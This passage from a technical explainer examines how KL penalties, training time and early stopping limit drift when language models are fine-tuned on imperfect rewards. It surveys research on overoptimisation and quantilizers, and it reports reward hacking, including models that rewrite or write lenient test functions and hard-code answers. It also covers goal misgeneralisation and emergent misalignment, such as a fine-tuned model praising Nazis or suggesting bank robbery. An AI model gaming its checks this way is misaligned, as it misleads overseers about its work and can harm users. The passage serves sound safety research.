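Even if every answer had its own adjustable score, plain gradient ascent would also treat rare answers differently. It would move each score in proportion to the answer's current probability, so the score of a one-in-a-million answer would at first move a million times more slowly than under exponentiated gradient descent. If two equally good answers start with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, their ratio stays at 2 under exponentiated gradient descent but grows under plain gradient ascent.

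Finally, the effective reward isn't fixed. GRPO rescales each reward relative to the other answers sampled for the same prompt, so the same answer can receive a lower reward as the model improves. PPO removes the incentive to change an answer's probability too much in one update. With Adam, the size of a step hardly depends on the size of the gradient.

A developer therefore can't use the learning rate times the number of steps as ηT in the formulas above. KL is still easy to estimate by sampling answers from the trained model and comparing their log-probabilities under the trained and starting models.

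### Three bounds on what can change

If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then Z is at least 1 and e^(ηT·r(y)) is at most e^(ηT). Exponentiated gradient descent therefore cannot make any output, or any set of outputs, more than e^(ηT) times as likely as it was in the starting model. At a training time ηT of 2, the cap is 7.4, so a disaster that began with a one-in-a-million chance stays below 7.4 in a million. At a training time of 20, the cap is 485 million, which limits only events that began with a probability below about 1 in 485 million.

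The cap holds no matter how bad the reward is, but it depends on the reward's scale, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling the training time. If a conversation earns a reward of up to 1 at each of 50 turns and training sums these rewards, the cap is e^(50ηT).

**A bound from KL alone.** Take any event with starting probability p and trained probability p′. Sorting outputs only into "event" and "no event" can't increase KL, so

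KL ≥ p′·ln(p′/p) + (1 − p′)·ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

The terms that involve only p′ add up to no less than −ln 2, and −(1 − p′)·ln(1 − p) is never negative. Dropping the latter leaves KL ≥ p′·ln(1/p) − ln 2, or

p′ ≤ (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/p)

This bound applies to any two models, whatever the training method:

| Starting probability | Limit at 0.5 nats | Limit at 2 nats | Limit at 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
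| 1 in 100 | 0.26 | 0.58 | none |
| 1 in a million | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.046 |

The numbers are high because some policies within 2 nats of the starting model do raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 18%, so a more careful derivation would not lower them.

**A bound on the error in the mean reward.** Let e(y) be the training reward minus the true reward, and suppose that it's sub-Gaussian with scale σ under the starting policy. This means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, or formally that

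ln E₀[e^(s(e − E₀e))] ≤ s²σ²/2 for every number s

where E₀ is the average under the starting policy. For any function h, a standard inequality says that the average of h under the trained policy is at most KL + ln E₀[e^h]. With h = s(e − E₀e) and s positive, it follows that the mean error rises by at most KL/s + sσ²/2. The best choice, s = √(2·KL)/σ, gives

rise in mean error ≤ σ√(2·KL)

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the same inequality for the reward itself. No training algorithm can raise a sub-Gaussian reward by more than this bound for a given KL, so a cap on KL limits useful improvement as well as error.

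This bound implies that the true gain is at least the gain in training reward minus σ√(2·KL). In the three-style example, the errors span a range of 0.5, so σ is at most 0.25. After a training time of 4, the mean rating has risen by 0.316 and the error term is 0.216, so the designers' value must have risen by at least 0.10. It has actually risen by 0.22. By a training time of 20, the guaranteed gain has fallen to 0.05.

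The bounds differ greatly in strength. With rewards between 0 and 1, KL is at most (ηT)²/8, because it grows at a rate of ηT times the variance of the reward, and that variance can't exceed ¼. For a training time ηT of 2, KL is therefore at most 0.5 nats. That alone guarantees only that an event with a starting probability of one in a million stays below 9%. The cap from training time keeps it below 0.00074%, about 12,000 times lower. KL is an average, so a huge increase in the probability of a few outputs adds little to it, while the cap limits every output separately. But the cap holds only when training adjusts the probabilities directly, so only the two weaker bounds apply to a neural network.

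### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, an agent with a built-in cap of the same kind. MIRI announced the proposal in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks the actions of a trusted base policy by the proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their original probabilities, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy. If the proxy leaves out some kind of harm, the expected amount of that harm is at most 1/q times that of the base policy, even if the harm is very rare and very large.

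A training time of ηT gives the same cap as a quantilizer with q = e^(−ηT). That quantilizer chooses from the top 13.5% of actions at a training time of 2, and from the top one in 485 million at 20. For a given cap, the quantilizer gets the highest possible proxy reward, because it raises the probabilities of the best actions as far as the cap allows and drops the rest. Exponentiated gradient descent spreads its increases more evenly and usually stays below its cap.

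Sampling n answers from the starting model and keeping the one with the best score also limits drift. No answer becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the starting model, and Mroueh proves under mild conditions that the KL divergence from that model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. With eight samples, this bound is about 1.2 nats.

Limiting divergence from a bad base policy does not make that policy good. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, finds that quantilizing has the better guarantee when the demonstrations are good enough and the proxy overestimates performance. If the proxy underestimates performance, plain imitation or full optimisation is the better choice.

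### When reward errors have heavy tails

The bound on mean error assumes that extreme errors are very rare. This assumption fails for heavy-tailed distributions, in which the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if rewards under the starting policy are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high mean reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

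The proof uses a high threshold t and raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t, for some constant c. Outputs with rewards above t then add at least about c to the mean reward. The KL divergence from the starting model is roughly (c/t)·ln(c/(t·F(t))), where F(t) is the original probability of exceeding t. For heavy tails, −ln F(t) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

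For instance, suppose rewards exceed t with probability 1/t³, and let c be 10. With t at 1,000, the policy obtains such rewards 1% of the time instead of once in a billion, and its KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.15 nats. With t at a million, the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats, and the mean reward still rises by at least 10. If the true reward is light-tailed, a divergence this small can hardly change its mean, so nearly all the apparent gain is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

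In the formula for π_T, heavy tails make Z infinite for any positive training time, so exponentiated gradient descent cannot take a first step. Quantilizers, which select only outputs above a proxy-score threshold, also fail if the error is independent of the true value and has sufficiently heavier tails. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected outputs returns to its starting level.

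Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see whether the error is heavy-tailed in practice. On 16,000 texts from a chat model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normal. Its scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to interpret. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable to begin with that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats, but the policy would gain less than 0.03 in mean reward. The search covered only a small part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

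Light tails aren't enough on their own. If the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true value indefinitely. But Kwa and colleagues think that real errors probably aren't independent of the true value, and suspect that this is why developers see overoptimisation even with light-tailed rewards. In one of their examples, the proxy is right on average at every level of true value, yet the average true value stays bounded however strict the selection. (They give its limit as 0. A direct calculation gives 1, which doesn't affect the point.)

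They also note that the theorem proves only that the bad policies exist, not that training finds them. A bounded reward rules these policies out, but it also hides real extremes. For example, if a trading system's reward stops falling at some maximum loss, the system has no incentive to avoid a larger one. Mroueh covers an intermediate case, in which the tails are somewhat heavier than those of a normal distribution. The bound then becomes σ√(2·KL) + c·KL for a constant c, and the second term soon dominates as KL grows.

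### Small KL, unwanted behaviour

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that penalising KL from a starting model that imitates people may not prevent bad actions that people would never take, because the imitator still gives those actions some probability. Suppose a person never does X and the imitator does X 1% of the time but otherwise closely matches the person. A trained model identical to the imitator also does X 1% of the time, so its KL from the imitator is zero, but its KL from the person is infinite.

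Their theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which gives some weight to every computable hypothesis about its demonstrators, and more to those with shorter programs. One hypothesis is that the demonstrators will go on behaving as usual. Another is that they'll behave as usual until some event that has never happened before, and then do whatever maximises the reward. If the second hypothesis needs a program 20 bits longer, it starts with about a millionth of the first's weight. Both make the same predictions until the event happens, so no amount of data from before then can distinguish them. Once it happens, a trained agent can switch to maximising reward, and the switch adds at most about 14 nats of KL divergence in total, however long the agent continues.

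More training data helps only by including simple events that were previously unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still unprecedented grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Real language models aren't ideal Bayesians, so the researchers also ran an experiment. Mixtral, an open language model, played a student, and a second copy trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. The teacher's reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. The researchers built the teacher's policy so that its KL over a 256-token episode could not exceed a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats.

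With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The teacher's first few empty replies used most of the budget. By then they had set a pattern, so continuing it added little KL divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher gave empty replies less reliably. GPT-3.5 rated the untrained teacher above the 10-nat one in 85% of comparisons and above the 20-nat one in 89%.

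A KL budget of 10 nats can make an event certain only if the starting model gives it a probability of at least about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teaching conversations consists of a teacher repeatedly ignoring the student. Longer episodes with the same total KL budget had at least as large a share of empty replies, even though their KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should track total KL.

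The experiment supports the claim that a policy can switch to simple, unwanted behaviour within a small KL budget. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't confirm that the highest-reward behaviour is generally simple, which the theorem also relies on. They also don't recommend replacing KL with other measures. They prove that under a limit on total variation distance (the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any event), only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the base policy is the trusted person. A finite KL at least ensures that anything impossible under the base policy remains impossible.

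One proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about how a person acts and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the person for help. If the set includes the true hypothesis, a model that stays within a given KL divergence of this imitator also stays within that divergence of the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

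### Does reinforcement learning stay close by itself?

These objections concern what a KL limit permits, but experiments on what actually happens in training are more encouraging. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed example answers. They taught a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. The reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty.

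In one study, researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on both the new task and unrelated ones. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them, most severely after training on mathematics.

To find out what predicts this forgetting, they pretrained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. The best predictor was KL(π₀‖π), the reverse of the usual RLHF penalty, measured on the new task alone. A curve fitted to it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for the usual direction and only 34% to 58% for three measures of how far the weights had moved. This is direct evidence that step D is weak when one measures displacement in weights. In the language models,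 the curve for KL(π₀‖π) accounted for 71% of the variation.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy training, in which the model learns from its own current answers. On the science questions, an on-policy method that used only correct answers stayed about as close to the starting model as GRPO did, so learning from mistakes wasn't the cause. In the digit task, supervised training on correct labels chosen to give the lowest possible KL caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

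The formula for π_T shows why success-or-failure rewards favour nearby solutions. Training multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so with unlimited training the policy becomes the starting policy restricted to correct answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other always-correct policy has a lower KL. If the model starts out right 20% of the time, the KL never exceeds ln 5, or 1.6 nats, and no answer becomes more than five times as likely. The reward imposes this limit, so early stopping isn't needed. Shenfeld and colleagues extend their minimum-KL result to restricted families of policies, under regularity conditions and with training idealised as a series of exact projections.

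The limit doesn't depend on the reward being right. Suppose the starting model gives correct answers 20% of the time and wrong answers that the checker accepts another 1% of the time. Exact training keeps the ratio between the two, so 4.8% of the final model's answers are wrong. A real network may not keep that ratio, because plain gradient ascent favours the accepted answers that are already more likely.

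Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2026) reached similar conclusions in concurrent work on Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. When they trained the largest Llama model on arithmetic puzzles, GRPO raised its puzzle score by 60.4 percentage points and its average on other tasks by 0.5. Supervised fine-tuning raised the puzzle score by only 25.5 points and lowered the average on other tasks by 36.4. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions.

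Forgetting also depended on how recently the model had generated the answers it was trained on. Supervised training on correct answers from the starting model still caused severe forgetting. Generating new answers at the start of every pass through the data removed most of it, and took less computation than sampling at every step.

But Chen and colleagues found a much looser link between KL and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks. One small Llama model moved 70.6 nats from its starting point, measured by KL(π₀‖π), while learning the arithmetic puzzles, and lost nothing on other tasks. A small Qwen model moved only 3.0 nats while training on its own answers to general-knowledge questions, but its average score on other tasks fell by 14 points.

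## Language models trained on imperfect rewards

Developers can test for forgetting with ordinary benchmarks. It is harder to tell how far a policy can move before further increases in reward make it worse at the intended objective, because that objective is expensive to measure during real training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around this by using a large reward model in place of human raters.

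### Gold scores that rise and then fall

Their "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and its scores counted as the truth. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, it labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict these labels, and then optimised a language model against each of them. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. This is overoptimisation, in which further gains on the training signal come with losses on the intended objective.

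Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score followed one formula for best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, and another for reinforcement learning with PPO:

best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 samples per question, or about 6 nats. The formula also predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold at the very start of training, where its slope would be infinite.

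Setting the derivative of the reinforcement-learning formula to zero gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. With invented values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 4.5, or a KL of 20 nats, with a gain of 0.90. The gain is 0.76 at 5 nats, 0.55 at 80 nats and zero at 148 nats. For any α and β, a run that stops at a quarter of the peak's KL gets 85% of the maximum gain, while one that continues to four times the peak's KL gets 61%. If the formula is right, stopping too early loses less of the gain than stopping too late by the same factor.

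Gao and colleagues mainly blame the fall in the gold score on answers unlike those on which the reward model was accurate. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may go on rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Simple random noise in the reward model can't explain the fall. If the smaller model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of every gain in that score would be real, and the gold score would never go down.

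This is a mild test of step C, because more labels made the smaller models better by the gold model's standard, but more labels wouldn't correct a bias that all raters share. The gold model stands in for the raters, so the curves don't measure any gap between what raters reward and what the designers want.

### A penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the gold score at a given KL did not measurably improve. A stronger penalty only made the run settle earlier on the same curve, an effect they called "akin to early stopping". Exponentiated gradient descent would behave exactly this way, since a penalty of strength λ leads to the same policy as training for time 1/λ. But the researchers warned that their finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before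 a run.

Later work gives reason to take the warning seriously. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a stronger penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL, although training may then need more steps. Experiments that move the penalty's reference point during training also show that two runs can reach the same KL with different gold scores.

### Moving the reference

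NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL penalty can come to dominate the loss in a long GRPO run, which shrinks updates and stalls progress. The team therefore made occasional resets, mainly when validation scores fell or stalled. Each reset replaced the penalty's reference, normally the starting model, with a recent copy of the model being trained, and restarted the optimiser. Extending the first stage without a reset led to a sharp drop in programming scores. With resets, a 1.5-billion-parameter model kept improving through most of eight stages and about 16,000 GPU-hours.

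After a reset, the penalty no longer limits drift from the original model. If training reaches the optimum in every stage, each stage reweights an answer with reward r by the same factor, e^(r/λ). *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) notes that i stages therefore end at the same policy as a single stage with a penalty of λ/i. Each stage adds another 1/λ of training time.

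In the example with three answer styles, a penalty of 0.5 keeps the assistant 0.21 nats from its starting policy. If the reference is updated after each stage, ten stages with the same penalty produce the same policy as a training time of 20. The assistant is then 0.73 nats from the start and flatters in 88% of its answers. The training log would hardly show this drift, since the KL from the latest reference is only 0.002 nats in the tenth stage. The sum over all ten stages is only 0.29 nats, because KL divergences don't add up the way lengths do. A developer who wants to know the total drift has to keep the original model and measure against it.

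In real training, resets and a weaker penalty have different effects. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, again using a larger reward model's score (the gold score) as the true reward. A Pythia model with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 62.2% of the time with a tuned fixed penalty and 78.1% of the time with resets. At a given KL from the starting model, resets gave a higher gold score than any fixed penalty. Weakening the penalty stage by stage, as λ/i, helped less. The advantage of resets did not extend to a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, for which the two methods were about level.

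Ackermann and colleagues propose an explanation based on the implicit penalty that finite steps place on steep regions. Within each stage, the gradient spikes, then shrinks once the reward levels off. As it shrinks, the reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's own answers. They also tested an explicit penalty on the gradient's length, using school mathematics problems and a small language model as the judge. Training with no penalty cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and to 67.8% with the gradient penalty. The researchers caution that a reward can also be flat in the wrong place, which would make a small gradient misleading.

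Resets don't change the reward model. Another remedy is to replace it with one trained on fresh labels, and Gao and colleagues estimate how much this could help. If a run covers the distance d in k equal parts, with a new reward model for each, the gold gain rises by βd ln k, assuming that α and β stay the same and the distances of the parts sum to d. With the invented values above, using four reward models in turn would raise the gain at d = 4.5 from 0.90 to about 2.1.

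### When a loophole takes over

Gold scores fall gradually, but performance on programming tasks can fall more abruptly, because a model may find a way to pass the tests without solving the problem, which is called reward hacking. In *SimHack* (2026), Deng, Bie and Ponomareva studied when reward hacking becomes the dominant behavior. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode programming problems. In most runs, the prompt named the function that would check the solution, run_tests(), but didn't include its code, so a model could write its own lenient version and get full reward. In the other runs, a model could hard-code the answers to the examples in the prompt.

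The researchers recorded 325 runs under 33 training recipes and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled outputs exploit the loophole. With the same starting model, onset varied with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers sampled per problem. Sampling more answers could make onset earlier, probably because a rare exploit is then more likely to appear and be rewarded. Putting easy problems first also led to an earlier onset than many other orders. Onset also varied between runs of the same recipe, depending on the random seed.

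How often a model exploited the loophole before training did not fully determine when it reached onset either. One starting model exploited the loophole more often than another but took longer to reach onset. Training time can't fully explain the timing, since two runs with the same step sizes and the same number of steps can reach onset at different points.

To predict onset before a run, the researchers built a simulator. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and anything else. At every simulated step, it draws answers from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities by learned amounts, which include the effect of one problem's answers on the others. The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict onset for eight recipes for the larger one. Its predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average.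 For comparison, the median onsets of two sets of five real runs of the same recipe differed by 23.5% on average.

Both methods have an error of exactly zero on one of the eight recipes, which has a lower learning rate, probably because runs without an onset count as having one at the last step. Without that recipe, the simulator is still more accurate, with an error of 12.9% compared with 26.9% for the other method. Four problem orders chosen with the simulator's help delayed onset in real runs by 96.6% on average compared with four baseline orders. But the method needs a reliable detector for the exploit, and it covers only problems from the pool that the reference runs used.

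### A few cheating examples

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) kept the reinforcement learning the same and varied the starting model. The task is to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. A model submits both a solution file and the file that tests it, so it can cheat by rewriting the test or changing the target. Of eight Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone.

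They then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 worked answers from OpenAI's o4-mini before starting reinforcement learning. As is common practice, they had kept only answers that passed the test, but about 190 (1.2%) had passed by cheating. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began. Within 100 steps, the susceptible ones started to exploit the test, and Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B ended with cheating rates above 96%. Llama-3.1-8B's rate stayed near zero. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating answers before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, its cheating rate stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning, and it solved about 78% of the problems properly.

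In a further experiment, the fine-tuning set was held at 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were examples of cheating. Models began cheating earlier when this share was larger. Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% at all three shares, while Qwen2.5-3B reached about 19% at the lowest share and around half at the other two.

A step count that was safe for the clean model would therefore have been far too high for the contaminated one. Similarly, a KL budget of 10 nats rules out a 96% cheating rate if the starting rate is one in a million, but allows it if the starting rate is 1.2%.

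### Direction as well as distance

Two training runs can change a model's weights by the same amount but in different directions. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, studied a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. For each weight matrix, they took the total change since the start of training and found its dominant output direction, the one in which the change acts most strongly. They compared these directions at steps 20 and 80.

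In a run without reward hacking, the average similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means an identical direction. In a run with hacking, the average was roughly 0.2 lower, and similarity fell below 0.1 in some layers. If we convert each average to a single angle, the run without hacking turned by about 37 degrees and the run with hacking by about 53. A bound on displacement can't detect such a turn. Karwowski and colleagues also found that policies change direction as the proxy and the true reward diverge, although they measured direction in behaviour and not in weights.

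The researchers also tried to prevent the true reward from falling. They trained the model briefly on clean examples, recorded the main directions in which its weights changed, and then allowed reinforcement learning to move the weights only along those directions. Under ordinary training, the true reward peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. With training restricted to five directions per matrix, it peaked at 0.530 and was still 0.529 after two passes.

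This evidence is preliminary and comes from one small model. The restriction discards part of every gradient, so some of the delay may come from slower movement rather than a better direction. The main results compare runs after equal numbers of steps. Comparing them at equal displacement would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Most of the reward comes early

If most of the reward gain comes early in training, stopping early may lose very little of it. Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta (2026), in *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training*, trained four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Between 70% and 80% of the reward gain came in roughly the first fifth of the run, and the reward then levelled off. GRPO scores each answer relative to the others sampled for the same question, so the model learns nothing from a question once all its sampled answers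 earn the same reward.

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the curves for different models may follow a single law,

reward after t steps = final reward × (1 − e^(−t/N^0.3))

where N is the model's size. If so, each doubling of the size would lengthen the time to any given share of the final reward by about 23%. The formula is steepest at the first step, however, so it misses the slow start that the researchers describe in all four models.

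They recommend early stopping to save computation, and they measured only the training reward. Deng, Huang and colleagues describe a run with a loophole, where the training reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps and the true reward later fell to zero. A flat reward curve can therefore mean the model has learned the task or has found the loophole. A plateau also doesn't always mean that useful learning is over, as NVIDIA's later stages show.

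### What carries over to another run

A step count transfers poorly even between identical recipes, given the 23.5% difference between two sets of five runs. It is also unreliable when the model changes. Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. After the same number of steps, the larger policy had moved less, measured by KL, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL. A KL budget would therefore have transferred well between these two policies, unlike a step count.

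Within one run without a penalty, the two measures give much the same information. KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as it would if each step moved the model the same distance in the same direction.

A KL budget set for one method does not carry over to another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for a similar effect on the gold score. Best-of-n sampling would need about 1.3 billion samples per question to reach the invented peak of 20 nats. *RePO* (2025) fits the same kind of curve with different measures, for a training method that keeps no reference model. It uses the average margin between preferred and rejected answers in place of KL, and GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores.

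A new reward model calls for a new budget as well. The peak depends exponentially on α/β, so small differences matter. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.18 in the invented example moves the peak from 20 nats to 35. The amount of preference data has a gentler effect, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. In their theoretical model, the gold scores of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A set of m comparisons involves at most 2m answers, so the most it can reveal is which of those is best. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, the gain in gold score is then at most

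σ√(2 × the smaller of KL and ln(1 + 2m))

Once KL exceeds ln(1 + 2m), where m is the number of comparisons, a larger KL budget can't raise the highest possible gain. Increasing m from 600 to 300,000 moves that threshold from 7.1 to 13.3 nats and raises the highest possible gain by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of up to 4 billion parameters. The largest gain, as scored by the gold model, closely followed the square root of ln m, although ln m itself fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy, so their KL budgets shouldn't be applied directly to PPO or GRPO, which use KL less efficiently.

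Reusing a KL budget is most reasonable when only the size of the policy changes and the training method, reward model and prompts stay the same, though Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes. Because the gold curve is fairly flat before its peak, a cautious developer could stop at a quarter of the KL at which the earlier run peaked and still expect about 85% of the gain. That margin doesn't protect against a loophole that the new starting model is much more likely to use. The developer would have to check the new model's own outputs for exploits both before and during training, because the contaminated models in *Countdown-Code* almost never cheated at first.

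## Fine-tuning on a narrow task and behaviour outside it

Gold scores and cheating rates measure a model's behaviour on prompts like the ones it trained on. Step E of the argument is that a limit on drift also applies to new kinds of input. Excess risk can't provide such a limit, because population loss is defined as an average over the source that the training examples came from.

### Two policies with the same loss

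Suppose a character in a video game moves right if its policy's output is positive and left if the output is negative. The policy has two inputs. The first is 1 if a coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left, and the second encodes the exit's direction in the same way. In training, the coin is always next to the exit, so the two inputs are always equal.

A linear policy with weights (1, 0) heads for the coin, and one with weights (0, 1) heads for the exit. They give the same output on every training input, so they have the same training loss and population loss. But if the coin is to the left and the exit to the right, the first policy outputs −1 and the second outputs 1.

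The limit on displacement applies to this new input, but it is consistent with both answers. Each policy is a distance of 1 from zero, and the input (−1, 1) has length 1.41, so by step D the output can change by up to 1.41 in either direction.

Stopping early doesn't make the character favour the coin either. Gradient descent from zero moves both weights equally, so the output for the new input stays at 0 however long training lasts. If the exit is ten times as conspicuous, so that its input is 10 or −10, its weight grows ten times as fast, and after even one training step the character heads for the exit whenever the coin and the exit conflict.

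Real training data usually include a few situations that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that a few may not be enough. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that training finds some policy within ε of the best possible return. If the distinguishing situations make up a share of training no larger than ε, at least one policy that meets this standard pursues the wrong goal perfectly after deployment. Its true return falls short of the best possible by more than βC, where β is the share of distinguishing situations in deployment and C is a shortfall that pursuing the wrong goal can cause in each of them. With β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, the shortfall is more than 0.72.

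Early stopping generally leaves a larger ε, which weakens the guarantee in this respect. The theorem proves only that the bad policy exists, not that training leads to it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also analyse a different objective, in which an adversary keeps choosing the training situations where the policy falls furthest short of the best policy. A policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is within ε of the best return under any mix of the available situations. The guarantee holds only if designers can train on situations that reveal a wrong goal and reward the right behaviour there. In maze-like test worlds, policies trained with existing methods of this kind pursued the wrong goal less often than policies from standard training, but they still sometimes did.

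### Running past the coin

The game in the example is a simplified version of CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used CoinRun for the first demonstration of goal misgeneralisation. When the coin moved, the agent kept its skills but used them to reach the wrong place.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and reported exact figures. They trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A policy that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped against the end wall indefinitely while the coin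 lay in view behind it.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at collecting it elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But 2% isn't a general threshold. In a maze, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept relying on the goal's usual location until they varied it over a fairly large region.

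### From insecure code to everything else

In CoinRun, nothing in the agent's training had taught it what to do when the coin moved. A chatbot's earlier training has usually covered ordinary conversation well, but a short fine-tuning run on a narrow task may still change how it behaves there. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts the 2025 discovery of this effect. After researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without warning the user, it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

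Fine-tuning on other narrow tasks has had the same effect. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly. OpenAI also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for giving incorrect information or writing vulnerable code.

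*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that changing one weight matrix in a 14-billion-parameter model with a rank-one update, the simplest kind, is enough to make the model broadly misaligned. Restricting the form of the update therefore doesn't confine its effects to the training task.

### Stopping before the misalignment appears

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) ran the most direct test of early stopping against this problem. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models from four families, with up to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. As a control, they also fine-tuned each model on secure code, because any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less safe. They repeated nearly all the open-model runs with a second random seed.

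Each open-model run made one pass through 5,400 examples in about 40 steps. The test for misalignment used 240 sentence openings on subjects such as deception, violence and power, none of which called for a harmful ending. Each model completed every sentence three times, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. The measure of emergent misalignment is the gap between the average scores of the secure-code and insecure-code models.

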